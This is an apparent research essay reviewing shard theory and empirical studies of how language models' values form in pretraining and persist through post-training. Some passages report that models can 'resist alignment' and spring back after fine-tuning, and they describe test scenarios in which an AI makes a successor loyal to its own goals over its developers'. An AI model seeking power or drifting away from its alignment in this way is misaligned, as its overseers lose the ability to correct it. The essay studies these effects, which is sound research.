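The push disappears when π reaches one half, so the network ends up producing the kind word as often as the letter-writers did. A reward of 1 for the kind word alone would instead give a push of π(1 − π), which stays above zero until the network always produces that word.

I think the most important difference for a theory of values is in what the reward favours. In the juice example, reward explains why a baby comes to want juice and not one of the many other things within reach. The reward implicit in prediction favours whatever people wrote, in proportion to how often they wrote it, rather than any particular value, so a base model's kindness comes mostly from the people who wrote its training text.

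### The narrow reading

Pope and Turner's 2022 essay suggests a narrow reading of "reinforcement event", in which something the learner thought or did leads to reward, and the reward strengthens the computations responsible. The essay treats predictive error separately, as the source of the world model. Turner keeps this division in his plan for a diamond-making AI, in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. On this reading, pretraining contains no reinforcement events, so a base model has no shards.

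The narrow reading favours the early-lifetime mapping, in which feedback builds shards on a world model learned through prediction. It is also compatible with the innate-structure mapping, since both place the first reinforcement event after pretraining, but it gives no reason to compare prediction with natural selection.

The view that predicting text is not reinforcement has a weakness. A base model that writes an affectionate letter still shows a value in shard theory's broad sense, so the theory needs either another account of how such values arise or a narrower definition of "value".

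### The broad reading

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained systems need not want reward. It makes the same point as the juice story, using the example of a person who eats pizza with friends. Few of her thoughts were about reward, so she mostly comes to value pizza and company. Turner proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because reward changes how the learner thinks.

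Under that description, prediction seems to count as reinforcement. Turner adds that a similar lesson applies to loss signals, the measures of error used in training by prediction. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), he uses "reward" and "loss" "somewhat interchangeably" and compares both to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. He also describes values as "decision-influences (also known as shards)", without requiring that reward produced them.

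A correction to the earlier essay makes the broad reading more plausible. Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he noted that this isn't true of policy gradient methods in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Training a language model to predict text does the same to its outputs, and under the corrected wording it doesn't matter whether the model was already inclined to produce them.

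Udell suggests more cautiously in *Shard Theory: An Overview* that a general theory of deep reinforcement learning may also have implications for supervised models, which would be convenient because they are much easier to experiment on. If it does, researchers could look for shard-like structures in a base model, but that wouldn't mean every prediction is a reward.

Turner didn't claim that pretraining gives language models shards either. He wrote that starting reinforcement learning from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations in a way he had "not yet tried to analyze". In a note added in September 2023, he limited the essay to reinforcement learning with policy gradient methods that don't plan using a model of their environment. The broad reading is an inference from how he describes updates and goes beyond what he claimed.

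Turner's main thesis is also disputed. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward really is the optimisation target for a broad range of algorithms. De Font Reaulx distinguishes two things people expect of reward in humans. It should provide update signals, which should be simple enough to be innate, and it should be something a person tries to achieve. Prediction error meets the first requirement. Someone who accepts Gwern's view and someone who accepts Turner's would disagree about whether it must also meet the second to count as reward.

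If Turner is right that reward need not become a goal, the broad reading sensibly implies that a base model shouldn't come to value accurate prediction, just as a baby who got sugar by reaching for it doesn't come to value her sugar circuit. The model should just write as people write in a given context. Any shards it has would concern the things that guided its successful predictions, such as a character's loyalty to a friend, and it would have no reason to steer a story towards an easily predictable ending.

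The broad reading supports the cultural-inheritance mapping, because the implicit reward is always for doing what another person did. The prediction update also resembles Najar and colleagues' equation for imitation, in which each observed choice raised a symbol's value Q in proportion to 1 − Q. Prediction raises the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gave that token. In both cases another person's choice takes the place of a reward, and its effect shrinks as the learner comes to favour that choice. The match isn't exact, because Najar's equation updates a value rather than a logit, and Najar's participants also learned from points they won themselves.

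Byrnes could accept the equation and still deny that people learn this way. He thinks people imitate only because they want to, and a base model has no such motive. The implicit reward would then describe the feature of pretraining that he thinks has no human counterpart.

### Choosing between them

The broad reading describes the updates correctly, but it counts too many events as reinforcement. The derivation isn't specific to text or agents, so it applies equally well to a network that labels photographs, which receives an implicit reward of 1/π whenever it correctly labels a photograph "cat". If that is enough to form a shard, then "built up by reinforcement" means little more than "learned", and shard theory no longer explains why people value only some of the things they know about.

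The narrow reading keeps that explanation, so it seems the better account of what Pope and Turner meant. Even on that reading, a base model's tendencies could still be as strong as shards. The STaR case shows that training on a person's text and training on the model's own rewarded text can change the weights in identical ways. Later training can act only on the weights, so two tendencies with different histories could be equally hard to change. Experiments on trained models are needed to find out whether they are.

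## Whether values from pretraining survive post-training

If later training can act only on the weights, one way to compare the mappings is to follow a base model's tendencies through post-training. The mappings suggest different results:

| Mapping | What a base model should contain | What post-training should do |
|---|---|---|
| Early lifetime learning | Concepts, with little that favours one value over another | Build the values, so that models given the same feedback end up alike |
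| Innate structure | A definite disposition that shows across many prompts | Modify the disposition, which lasts and may return |
| Cultural inheritance | Many people's values, some far more common than others | Select among them quickly, and leave the mixture alone where feedback has no bearing on it |

Someone who thinks pretraining has no single human counterpart could accept any of these results.

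A value from pretraining can survive because post-training penalized it but didn't remove it, or because post-training never penalized it. These two cases are easy to confuse, but only the first would suggest a strong disposition.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, from the base model onwards. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to "close the gates and stop immigration". Each model answered every question five times at regular points in training, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found 92 per cent agreement.

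Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers substantially and early. When the team fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak in the first 9 per cent of training. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15. The datasets lean in the same directions, although people mostly use both to teach models to follow instructions. Of the relevant examples the team sampled, 72 per cent in WildChat were neutral and 67 per cent in Alpaca were supportive.

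The same base model acquired two different sets of opinions, depending on which examples it was trained to imitate. This is hard to reconcile with a strong innate disposition, at least on immigration. It fits the early-lifetime mapping better, but not perfectly, because supervised fine-tuning involves no reward. Fine-tuning on a fairly small set of texts changed the opinions, which looks more like selecting a way of writing the model had already learned than like a baby learning from the reward of sugar.

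The team then trained the models on two popular sets of human or machine preferences, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simplified relative called SimPO, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They conclude that this stage changes values very little, which is true of some of their results. But on one of the datasets, SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points and PPO raised it by 20, both larger shifts than the one Alpaca produced on immigration.

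Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference data contained little that would change the models' opinions. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. So the team took 9,453 prompts from the same datasets, had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each, and varied which answer was labeled as preferred. DPO greatly increased the smallest Llama model's support for immigration when supportive answers were preferred, but moved it only part of the way toward opposition when opposing answers were preferred. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either direction, which the team attributes to a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The stance changed more when they weakened the penalty.

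Opinions from fine-tuning often survived preference training because the preference data didn't oppose them or because the developers' settings limited change, so their survival doesn't show that they were deeply rooted. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately didn't study pretraining, so their study shows how easily fine-tuning can change a base model's opinions but not where those opinions came from.

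Gemini, a commercial model, provides similar evidence. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the model's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised the team, and they don't claim that it holds for other models. The result also doesn't show how much each of the two stages contributes. A follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted behaviour from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. The behaviour might come from pretraining in those cases, but the team considers seven hypotheses.

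### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

Pope counts reward models as part of the counterpart to human reward circuitry. But developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it starts with whatever that language model has learned.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave the models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer. Some of the same researchers had earlier compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

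The new study found this pattern more widely. Across 27 positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The differences reversed on 27 negative prompts about the worst thing ever. The effect was medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-scoring tokens included five about relationships and none about achievement, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.67 about relationships and 2.33 about achievement.

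To find the source, Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities the underlying language models gave to 82 of these words. The same split appeared in small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models and in their pretrained-only versions. This is good evidence that the difference begins in pretraining. It contradicts the simplest form of the early-lifetime expectation, in which a base model has concepts of love and freedom but no leaning towards either.

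The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. On a set of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With another dataset, substantially reducing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others after that many. In another team's pair of models, a large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

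These experiments started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't isolate what survives from pretraining. Meta and Google had already post-trained the models in their own ways. The comparisons may also have included few that bore on whether love is better than freedom. This matters because, as Pope pointed out, reinforcement learning in theory only reweights what the pretrained model might already write. A similar formula that Christian and colleagues use implies that, for any two answers, the odds after training are the odds before training multiplied by a factor that depends only on the difference in reward:

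$$\frac{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\beta\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}$$

Here π is the probability of answer y to prompt x, r is its reward, and β sets how much the reward counts. If a base model is four times as likely to answer "love" as "freedom" and both answers earn the same reward, the tuned model will keep that ratio. This helps explain why preference data leaves a model's values mostly unchanged when the answers being compared don't differ in values.

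Pretraining also enters the equation twice, through the base model's probabilities and through r, since the reward model began as a language model too. Shard theory's account of human development has no equivalent of the influence on r, because a baby's sugar detector doesn't depend on what her culture has written about sugar.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found similar persistence with a more natural task. They asked models what a speaker would say to a friend who had baked, for instance, a one-star cake. From the answers, they estimated how much weight a model gave to being informative, being kind, and appearing to be one or the other. They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model with every combination of two feedback datasets and two algorithms. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training,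 and Qwen continued to put more weight on being informative than Llama did.

PPO did bring all four of its combinations to about the same result on one measure, the balance between how informative and how kind a speaker wants to appear. So whether a difference survives depends partly on which value the researchers measure. The models had also been instruction-tuned before the experiment, so the lasting difference between Qwen and Llama may not come from pretraining alone.

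### Whether tuned models spring back

Post-training might also suppress a disposition without removing it, and the disposition could then return when training changes direction. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining.

Ji and colleagues start from the link between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a text with probability p, so a text with a probability of one in eight takes three bits. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes to store. Ji and colleagues therefore treat a trained model as a single compression scheme for all its training data. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and the best scheme overall prioritizes the largest dataset.

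Now suppose that a model has learned from a huge pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂, and that developers add an even smaller set of new data, D₃. The new data make the model slightly worse at compressing both older sets. Under the paper's assumptions, the changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ are inversely proportional to the sizes of the sets, up to a constant factor:

$$\frac{\Delta_2}{\Delta_1} \approx \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

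If the pretraining set is a million times larger than the alignment set, the model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates about a million times faster than its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to pulling on two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches further.

The derivation assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on them in sequence, and recent data can have an influence far out of proportion to its volume. WildChat is tiny compared with the pretraining data of a Llama model, but training on it changed the model's answers on immigration almost immediately. The theorem may describe how the balance between datasets would eventually settle, but it doesn't establish what happens in ordinary fine-tuning.

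In one of two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models and saved three successive versions of each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some of the differences were very small, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so the earlier versions' answers may have been easier to predict.

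The other experiment tested for a rebound. The team trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They did the same with safe and unsafe answers to questions. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the model nearing its pretraining distribution. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

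However, the second round of training pushed the models towards the opposite behaviour. Training them on something neutral, and checking whether they still drifted back, would help show that they were returning to what they had learned in pretraining. If they were simply returning, all the models would also have ended at about the same level, but the ones with the most positive training ended lowest. The experiment does show that post-training can be easy to undo, at least for the tone of a review and the safety of an answer. It is weaker evidence about values such as fairness or loyalty.

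Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tried to remove preferences they had put into a model. They took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently, and fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama base model on different mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers. Among the copies' answers that matched either party, the share that matched the Democrats ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on a mixture with 40 to 60 per cent Democratic answers, was enough to bring any copy to an even split.

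Other methods were less effective. DPO on a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and some training sequences that included reinforcement learning couldn't restore an even split with any mixture. So how long a preference lasts depends heavily on the training method, which Ji and colleagues' ratio of dataset sizes leaves out.

A model's earlier training still affected how it responded to fine-tuning, even after its answers had changed. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two groups of models on Republican answers, one that had always favoured the Democrats and one that had switched to them from the Republicans. Among models with three stages of training, the first group changed 28 per cent of its Democratic answers and the second changed 83 per cent. Among models with two stages, the difference was smaller (26 against 37 per cent).

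The preference that returned in this apparent rebound came from an earlier round of fine-tuning, not from pretraining. Models may revert to whatever they learned first, in which case a rebound doesn't show that pretraining supplies anything like an instinct. Preferences from pretraining may still be harder to remove, since a model has seen them in many more contexts than a few hundred survey questions provide.

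### Asking a base model what it values

Liu and colleagues didn't score their base models before supervised fine-tuning, because a model has to learn to reply with the number of an option before anyone can survey it. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes a similar problem with models that judge the quality of writing or other work. A base model with 8 billion weights gave only scores of 0 or 10. Base models with 12 billion weights used more of the scale but failed a basic check in every task. The paper therefore doesn't attribute differences between base and instruction-tuned models to post-training's effect on preferences, because instruction tuning also gave the models the ability to judge.

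In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), base models showed no political lean on average. This suggested that pretraining might contribute little to chatbots' political leanings, but the average is hard to interpret because the base models' answers were often incoherent or contradictory. A model with no opinions and a model that writes as a socialist half the time and as a conservative the other half could both have a neutral average. The early-lifetime mapping predicts something like the first model, and the cultural mapping predicts something like the second.

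Unlike a person who fills in a questionnaire twice, a base model may answer a survey as a different author each time. It continues whatever text it receives, and the wording of a question, or even the format of the page, can suggest a different author. Researchers can average over many wordings, but then they measure something closer to the opinion of a crowd.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested models on 239 political statements from European voting guides. They worded each statement in several ways, including negations, and combined the wordings with 12 sets of instructions. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. From these they computed a model's stance on each of eight policy issues, such as migration and the environment. A score near 1 or −1 means that the model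 answers consistently, and 0 means that its answers vary.

The base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, though its stance was not statistically significant on two of the eight issues. Across all eight, its stances correlated at about 0.92 with those in samples of its pretraining text. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with those in the fine-tuning data. Pythia, an older base model that gave many invalid answers, showed a weaker correlation of 0.66 that was not statistically significant.

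These results suggest that OLMo 3 had political leanings before post-training, but they don't show that those leanings survived it. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by less than two to one in the pretraining data and by more than six to one in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning could have produced the same stances in a model that had none. Ceron and colleagues also stress that their correlations don't establish what caused the stances, and each correlation is based on only eight issues.

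Earlier work on the first OLMo models gave a different result for post-training. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between the models' views on United States Supreme Court cases and the views in their post-training data. However, only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in the fine-tuning data, and only 10 in the preference data. Counting explicit opinions may also miss some of the data's influence. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on a teacher model's answers to mathematics problems picked up the teacher's political preferences, even though this data contained no political opinions.

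Christian and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties. They measured the probability of "love", which doesn't require a base model to follow instructions, and used 54 prompts instead of one. But a preference between single words is a limited measure of a value, and some of the difference could reflect the kinds of text in which each word appears.

None of these studies tests whether a value still guides a model when acting on it means giving something up. Murthy and colleagues come closer than a survey does, because their models had to trade honesty against kindness, but the models only chose what to say about an imaginary cake. Reward scores affect behaviour more directly, since they determine what later training strengthens, but Christian and colleagues trained reward models, not the assistants that would learn from them. The coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues came closest.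 Only the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to its preferred task, so post-training seems to have added a preference that affected behaviour, not just preserved one.

### Selection from an uneven mixture

The cultural mapping fits these results best. If a base model has learned many people's ways of valuing things, a small set of examples can quickly make one of them dominant, as WildChat and Alpaca did. Where feedback doesn't distinguish between values, the original mixture should remain, which would explain why reward models keep their leanings towards love or freedom. The innate-structure mapping also predicts lasting differences between base models, but it doesn't predict that a modest amount of fine-tuning could change a model's opinions.

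The early-lifetime mapping can fit most of the evidence if its defenders accept that learning to predict text produces weak leanings as well as concepts. Fine-tuning should then work at nearly the same speed under this mapping as under the cultural mapping, because in both cases the model already has the concepts it needs. Experiments that alter the pretraining text would give better evidence of where the leanings come from.

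Researchers would need to measure how much a base model's values vary between contexts, not only their average, to separate the cultural mapping from the innate one. A single disposition should stay fairly steady when the apparent author changes, while an inherited mixture should vary widely until post-training narrows it. Ceron and colleagues found that base models' answers varied more than those of post-trained models, as the cultural mapping predicts. But they attribute the weak signal to the base models' inability to follow instructions, which would make the answers vary whatever values the models had.

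## Whether it matters that feedback comes after pretraining

A child gets reward from birth, while a language model normally gets none until most of its learning is over. Pope regarded this as a real difference. He told AXRP in 2023 that human reward circuitry supervises thought throughout life, and that circuitry that switched on only after childhood "would be absurd for a biological organism". He thought a new experiment had reduced the difference by supplying feedback throughout pretraining.

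Giving a model feedback during pretraining, rather than after it, might lead the model to form different values, or it might only make the same values harder to change. If it only makes them harder to change, pretraining followed by feedback is a reasonable approximation of how children form values, though the resulting values are less stable. If it leads to different values, developers who wait until after pretraining to give feedback are using a different process from the one that forms human values.

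### Feedback as a label on the text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small language models, with 124 million weights, on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid offensive remarks, personal details such as email addresses, and badly formatted Python code. An automatic scorer for each fault rated every sentence or line of the training data. In the method that worked best, conditional training, the team put a "good" or "bad" tag before each one according to its score, and the model learned to predict the tags along with the text. To generate text, they prompted the trained model with the "good" tag.

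An ordinary model's writing had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, compared with 0.0011 for a model trained with tags, although the training text for both contained the same offensive sentences.

The team also tested starting feedback late. They took ordinary models trained on half or nine-tenths of the data and trained them with feedback on the rest. For leaks of personal details, where lower scores are better, the model with tags throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when feedback covered the second half and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth.

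However, the models that got feedback from the start also got two or ten times as much of it as the models that got it late. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the quantity of feedback matters, so their comparison can't show that early feedback is better than the same amount given late. They also left out reinforcement learning as a way to give late feedback, because their attempts at it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

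### Whether the tags are a kind of reward

Pope described the method as "essentially RL throughout the entire language model pre-training process". The training objective doesn't support this. It is still the log probability of the text, with the tags as extra tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \ldots)$$

In conditional training, each x is a sentence and each c is its tag. The model generates no text during training, so it has no behaviour of its own to reinforce. The training also makes offensive sentences more likely rather than discouraging them, but only after a "bad" tag. Conditional training therefore contains no reinforcement events, on the narrow reading of that term.

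Korbak and colleagues call their approach closely related to offline reinforcement learning, in which a learner works from a fixed record of behaviour with rewards attached. They also tried two established offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which give more weight to sentences with higher rewards. Both reduced the unwanted content only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. The success that Pope cited therefore came from predicting labelled text.

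His description makes more sense given his view that reinforcement learning amounts to sampling behaviour conditional on high reward. A model prompted with a "good" tag does this directly. But this describes the finished model's behaviour, whereas shard theory is about how reward builds up an influence on behaviour over many episodes.

Pope also compared the tags to the way the genome steers an animal, as when salt-deprived rats seek out a source of salt they had always disliked. Developers can't locate a network's concept of politeness in advance, but they can put a tag before polite sentences, and training will link the tag to whatever the network uses to represent politeness. A simple program could then switch between tags for polite and casual writing, or for fact and fiction, without any information about where the network represents those concepts. Pope thinks the genome does much the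 same with the taste of salt.

This is a good answer to the problem of information inaccessibility, but it only works if something can already recognise politeness. The rat has taste buds that detect salt, whereas Korbak and colleagues' toxicity scorer was a neural network about as large as the model they were training, and so much more complex than the simple reward circuitry in shard theory. The tag also works more like a switch than a value, since the model learns to continue from either tag and this training doesn't make it prefer the good one.

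### What later training wears away

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, used tags as part of a larger effort to make models safe before post-training. They rewrote harmful web pages to explain the harm, and added moral lessons and dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that a search procedure could later discard continuations likely to lead to the tag. An ordinary base model with 1.7 billion weights went along with harmful prompts 44 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for a model of the same size that had this pretraining.

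After the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals, the models looked about equally safe. The team then fine-tuned them on harmless school mathematics problems. Afterwards the ordinary model complied with 38.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 8.4 per cent for the specially pretrained model with the search procedure. When the team introduced the warning tag only during instruction tuning, compliance after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30 per cent.

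This is better evidence of a rebound than Ji and colleagues' film reviews, because mathematics doesn't push a model towards harmful answers. It also suggests that two models can behave alike after post-training but differ in how long the behaviour lasts. But the comparison has the same weakness as Korbak and colleagues' experiment, because a tag introduced in pretraining appears in far more text than one introduced in instruction tuning.

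Maini and colleagues compare their method to a careful upbringing, in which adults teach children about violence and injustice gradually and explain why both are wrong. This comparison fits the cultural mapping better than it fits Pope's, because the model reads lessons written by people or other models, and nobody responds to what it does.

Some of the same researchers later varied the timing. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the safety material at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens or after 60 per cent. Until then, the models trained only on text that a classifier had rated as safe. If only the quantity of safety material mattered, the earliest start should always have worked best.

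With ordinary sampling, base models and instruction-tuned models were safest when safety training started after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining, and the safety of models that started at 20 per cent held up best after fine-tuning on mathematics. With the search procedure that uses the warning tag, starting at the beginning was best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a grasp of language and the world before safety training can teach it more than shallow rules. Pope and Turner likewise think a baby needs a proto-world-model before she can have recognisable values. The parallel is appealing but tentative, because Sam and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis and the best time to start depended on how they sampled from the model.

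### Stories about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-weight model, varying only the training text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then gave each base model thousands of questions with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own.

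| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices on questions the documents covered | Bad choices on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of bad behaviour | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of good behaviour | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Here the models differed in what they chose as well as in how durable their choices were.

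Later feedback had little chance to close this gap, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxicity and misuse, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. The study also used no reinforcement learning. Its result resembles Christian and colleagues' finding that reward models kept favouring love or freedom when the feedback had little bearing on the choice. The influence of pretraining wasn't straightforward, since the model trained on extra stories of bad AIs made fewer bad choices after post-training than the ordinary model.

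The content of the stories had a large effect, but adding the good ones early had at most a small one. When Tice and colleagues added the good stories throughout base training, the post-trained model made bad choices 13.2 per cent of the time. When they added about a tenth as many, and only in the last 1 per cent of base training, the rate was 15.2 per cent.

### Reward during pretraining

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) added reinforcement to training on ordinary text. Their model wrote out some reasoning before guessing the next token, and received a reward of 1 if the guess was correct and 0 otherwise. On the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 20.4 to 23.8 per cent. Despite the paper's title, they started with a 14-billion-weight model that had already learned to reason, so the experiment can't show what reward would do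 to a network that is still forming its concepts.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from base models instead. Their model also writes a thought, c, before the next token, x, but the reward depends on how much the thought helps:

$$r(c) = \log \frac{P(x \mid \text{context and } c)}{P_{\text{older}}(x \mid \text{context})}$$

The denominator comes from a slightly older average of the model, which predicts the token without using a thought. If the thought doubles the token's probability, the reward is about 0.69, and if it halves the probability, the reward is about −0.69. Training then strengthens the thoughts that received higher rewards than others in the same context.

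A Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights averaged 30.3 per cent on mathematics and science tests before this training and 36.0 per cent after it. Ordinary pretraining on the same text raised the average only to 30.9 per cent. After post-training, the average lead over ordinary pretraining fell by half, from 5.2 points to 2.6, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the gains "compound" with post-training.

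Both methods involve reinforcement even on the narrow reading, since the model produces a thought and the reward strengthens it. This makes them more like childhood than conditional training is, though not in timing, since both start from pretrained models. They reward only successful prediction, so a thought that helps the model predict an insult is rewarded as much as one that helps it predict a kindness. Under shard theory, we would expect such a reward to produce habits of useful thinking, but we would have no reason to expect anything like a fondness for juice or friends, which develops from reward for something in the world.

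### Does a late start close anything off?

People usually find a second language harder to learn if they start after childhood. Some researchers attribute this to an innate loss of flexibility as the brain matures. Others think that learning itself makes any network less flexible, in which case feedback given after a model has trained on trillions of tokens might come too late to change the model much.

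Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, trained models from scratch on pairs of languages, either mixed from the start or one after the other. The models learned the second language at least as well when it came later. They also forgot the first language once they stopped seeing it, whereas adults who emigrate usually keep theirs. The human pattern appeared only when the researchers added a penalty partway through training that made the weights harder to change. They consider this weak evidence for an innate cause in people. The results are stronger evidence that learning alone doesn't have to produce a critical period, at least for language.

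In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They instruction-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, from different points in pretraining. The version that had seen 3 trillion tokens did more than 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the version that had seen 2.3 trillion. They argue that long pretraining makes a model's performance more sensitive to any change in its weights. This may not be like a developmental window in people, since an adult brain seems to resist change, whereas these models change readily and lose some of their abilities when they do. Late feedback can still influence such a model, but it may do more damage.

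Order affects some kinds of learning. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that training on abstract data improved later question answering most when it came before ordinary language. It helped less in the middle of pretraining, and on average not at all afterwards. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) found that increasing the share of specialised data didn't make up for introducing it late. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) found that models with up to a billion weights learned English less well if they had begun with a very different kind of data, and links this to their limited capacity. These studies are about skills, and don't agree closely enough to imply a general rule for values.

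Karpathy's cold start problem gives developers a practical reason to delay reward, but the delay can be fairly short. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens raised its score on school mathematics from about 2 to about 18 per cent, although some runs at that stage failed to improve.

### How much reinforcement models now get

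When Pope spoke of "a little bit of RL", late training was a small part of the total. Korbak and colleagues cite two papers from 2022 in which fine-tuning took between 0.1 and 1.6 per cent of the training budget. For Olmo 3, post-training took about 16 per cent of the training time, and only part of that was reinforcement learning.

Comparable figures for the largest commercial models are hard to find. *Alignment Pretraining* says that pretraining typically uses most of the computing power, while Sutskever suspects that reinforcement learning now uses more at some companies. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which used chess as a test case, found that the best share of computing power for reinforcement learning grows with the total budget. It also found that starting reinforcement learning from a weakly pretrained model brings little benefit. If language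 models behave similarly, developers have a reason to use much more reinforcement learning but little reason to start it at the beginning of training.

If post-training used a larger share of computing power, it would look more like a substantial period of a person's life than a small final adjustment. But much of the new reinforcement learning rewards correct mathematics and working code, so developers could devote a much larger share of computing power to it without giving a model much more feedback about how to treat people.

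### Different values or firmer ones

There is better evidence that feedback or instruction during pretraining makes behaviour more durable than that it produces different values. Maini and colleagues' models behaved alike until they were trained on mathematics, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites several other studies in which pretraining data had more lasting effects than data from later stages. But the same paper found that scarce specialised data is best added later in pretraining.

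Tice and colleagues found that pretraining can also leave models with different values where later feedback doesn't bear on those values. But text added late worked almost as well as text added early, so the difference seems to depend more on what the models read than on when they read it.

None of these experiments reproduces what happens to a child, who gets reward for her own actions while her concepts are still forming. Conditional training labels sentences other people wrote, and RLP rewards only prediction. In every case the researchers also chose the text in advance, whereas a child's early rewards change what she goes on to learn. If feedback given while concepts are forming does produce different values, this effect on later learning is a likely cause, and training on fixed text would miss it.

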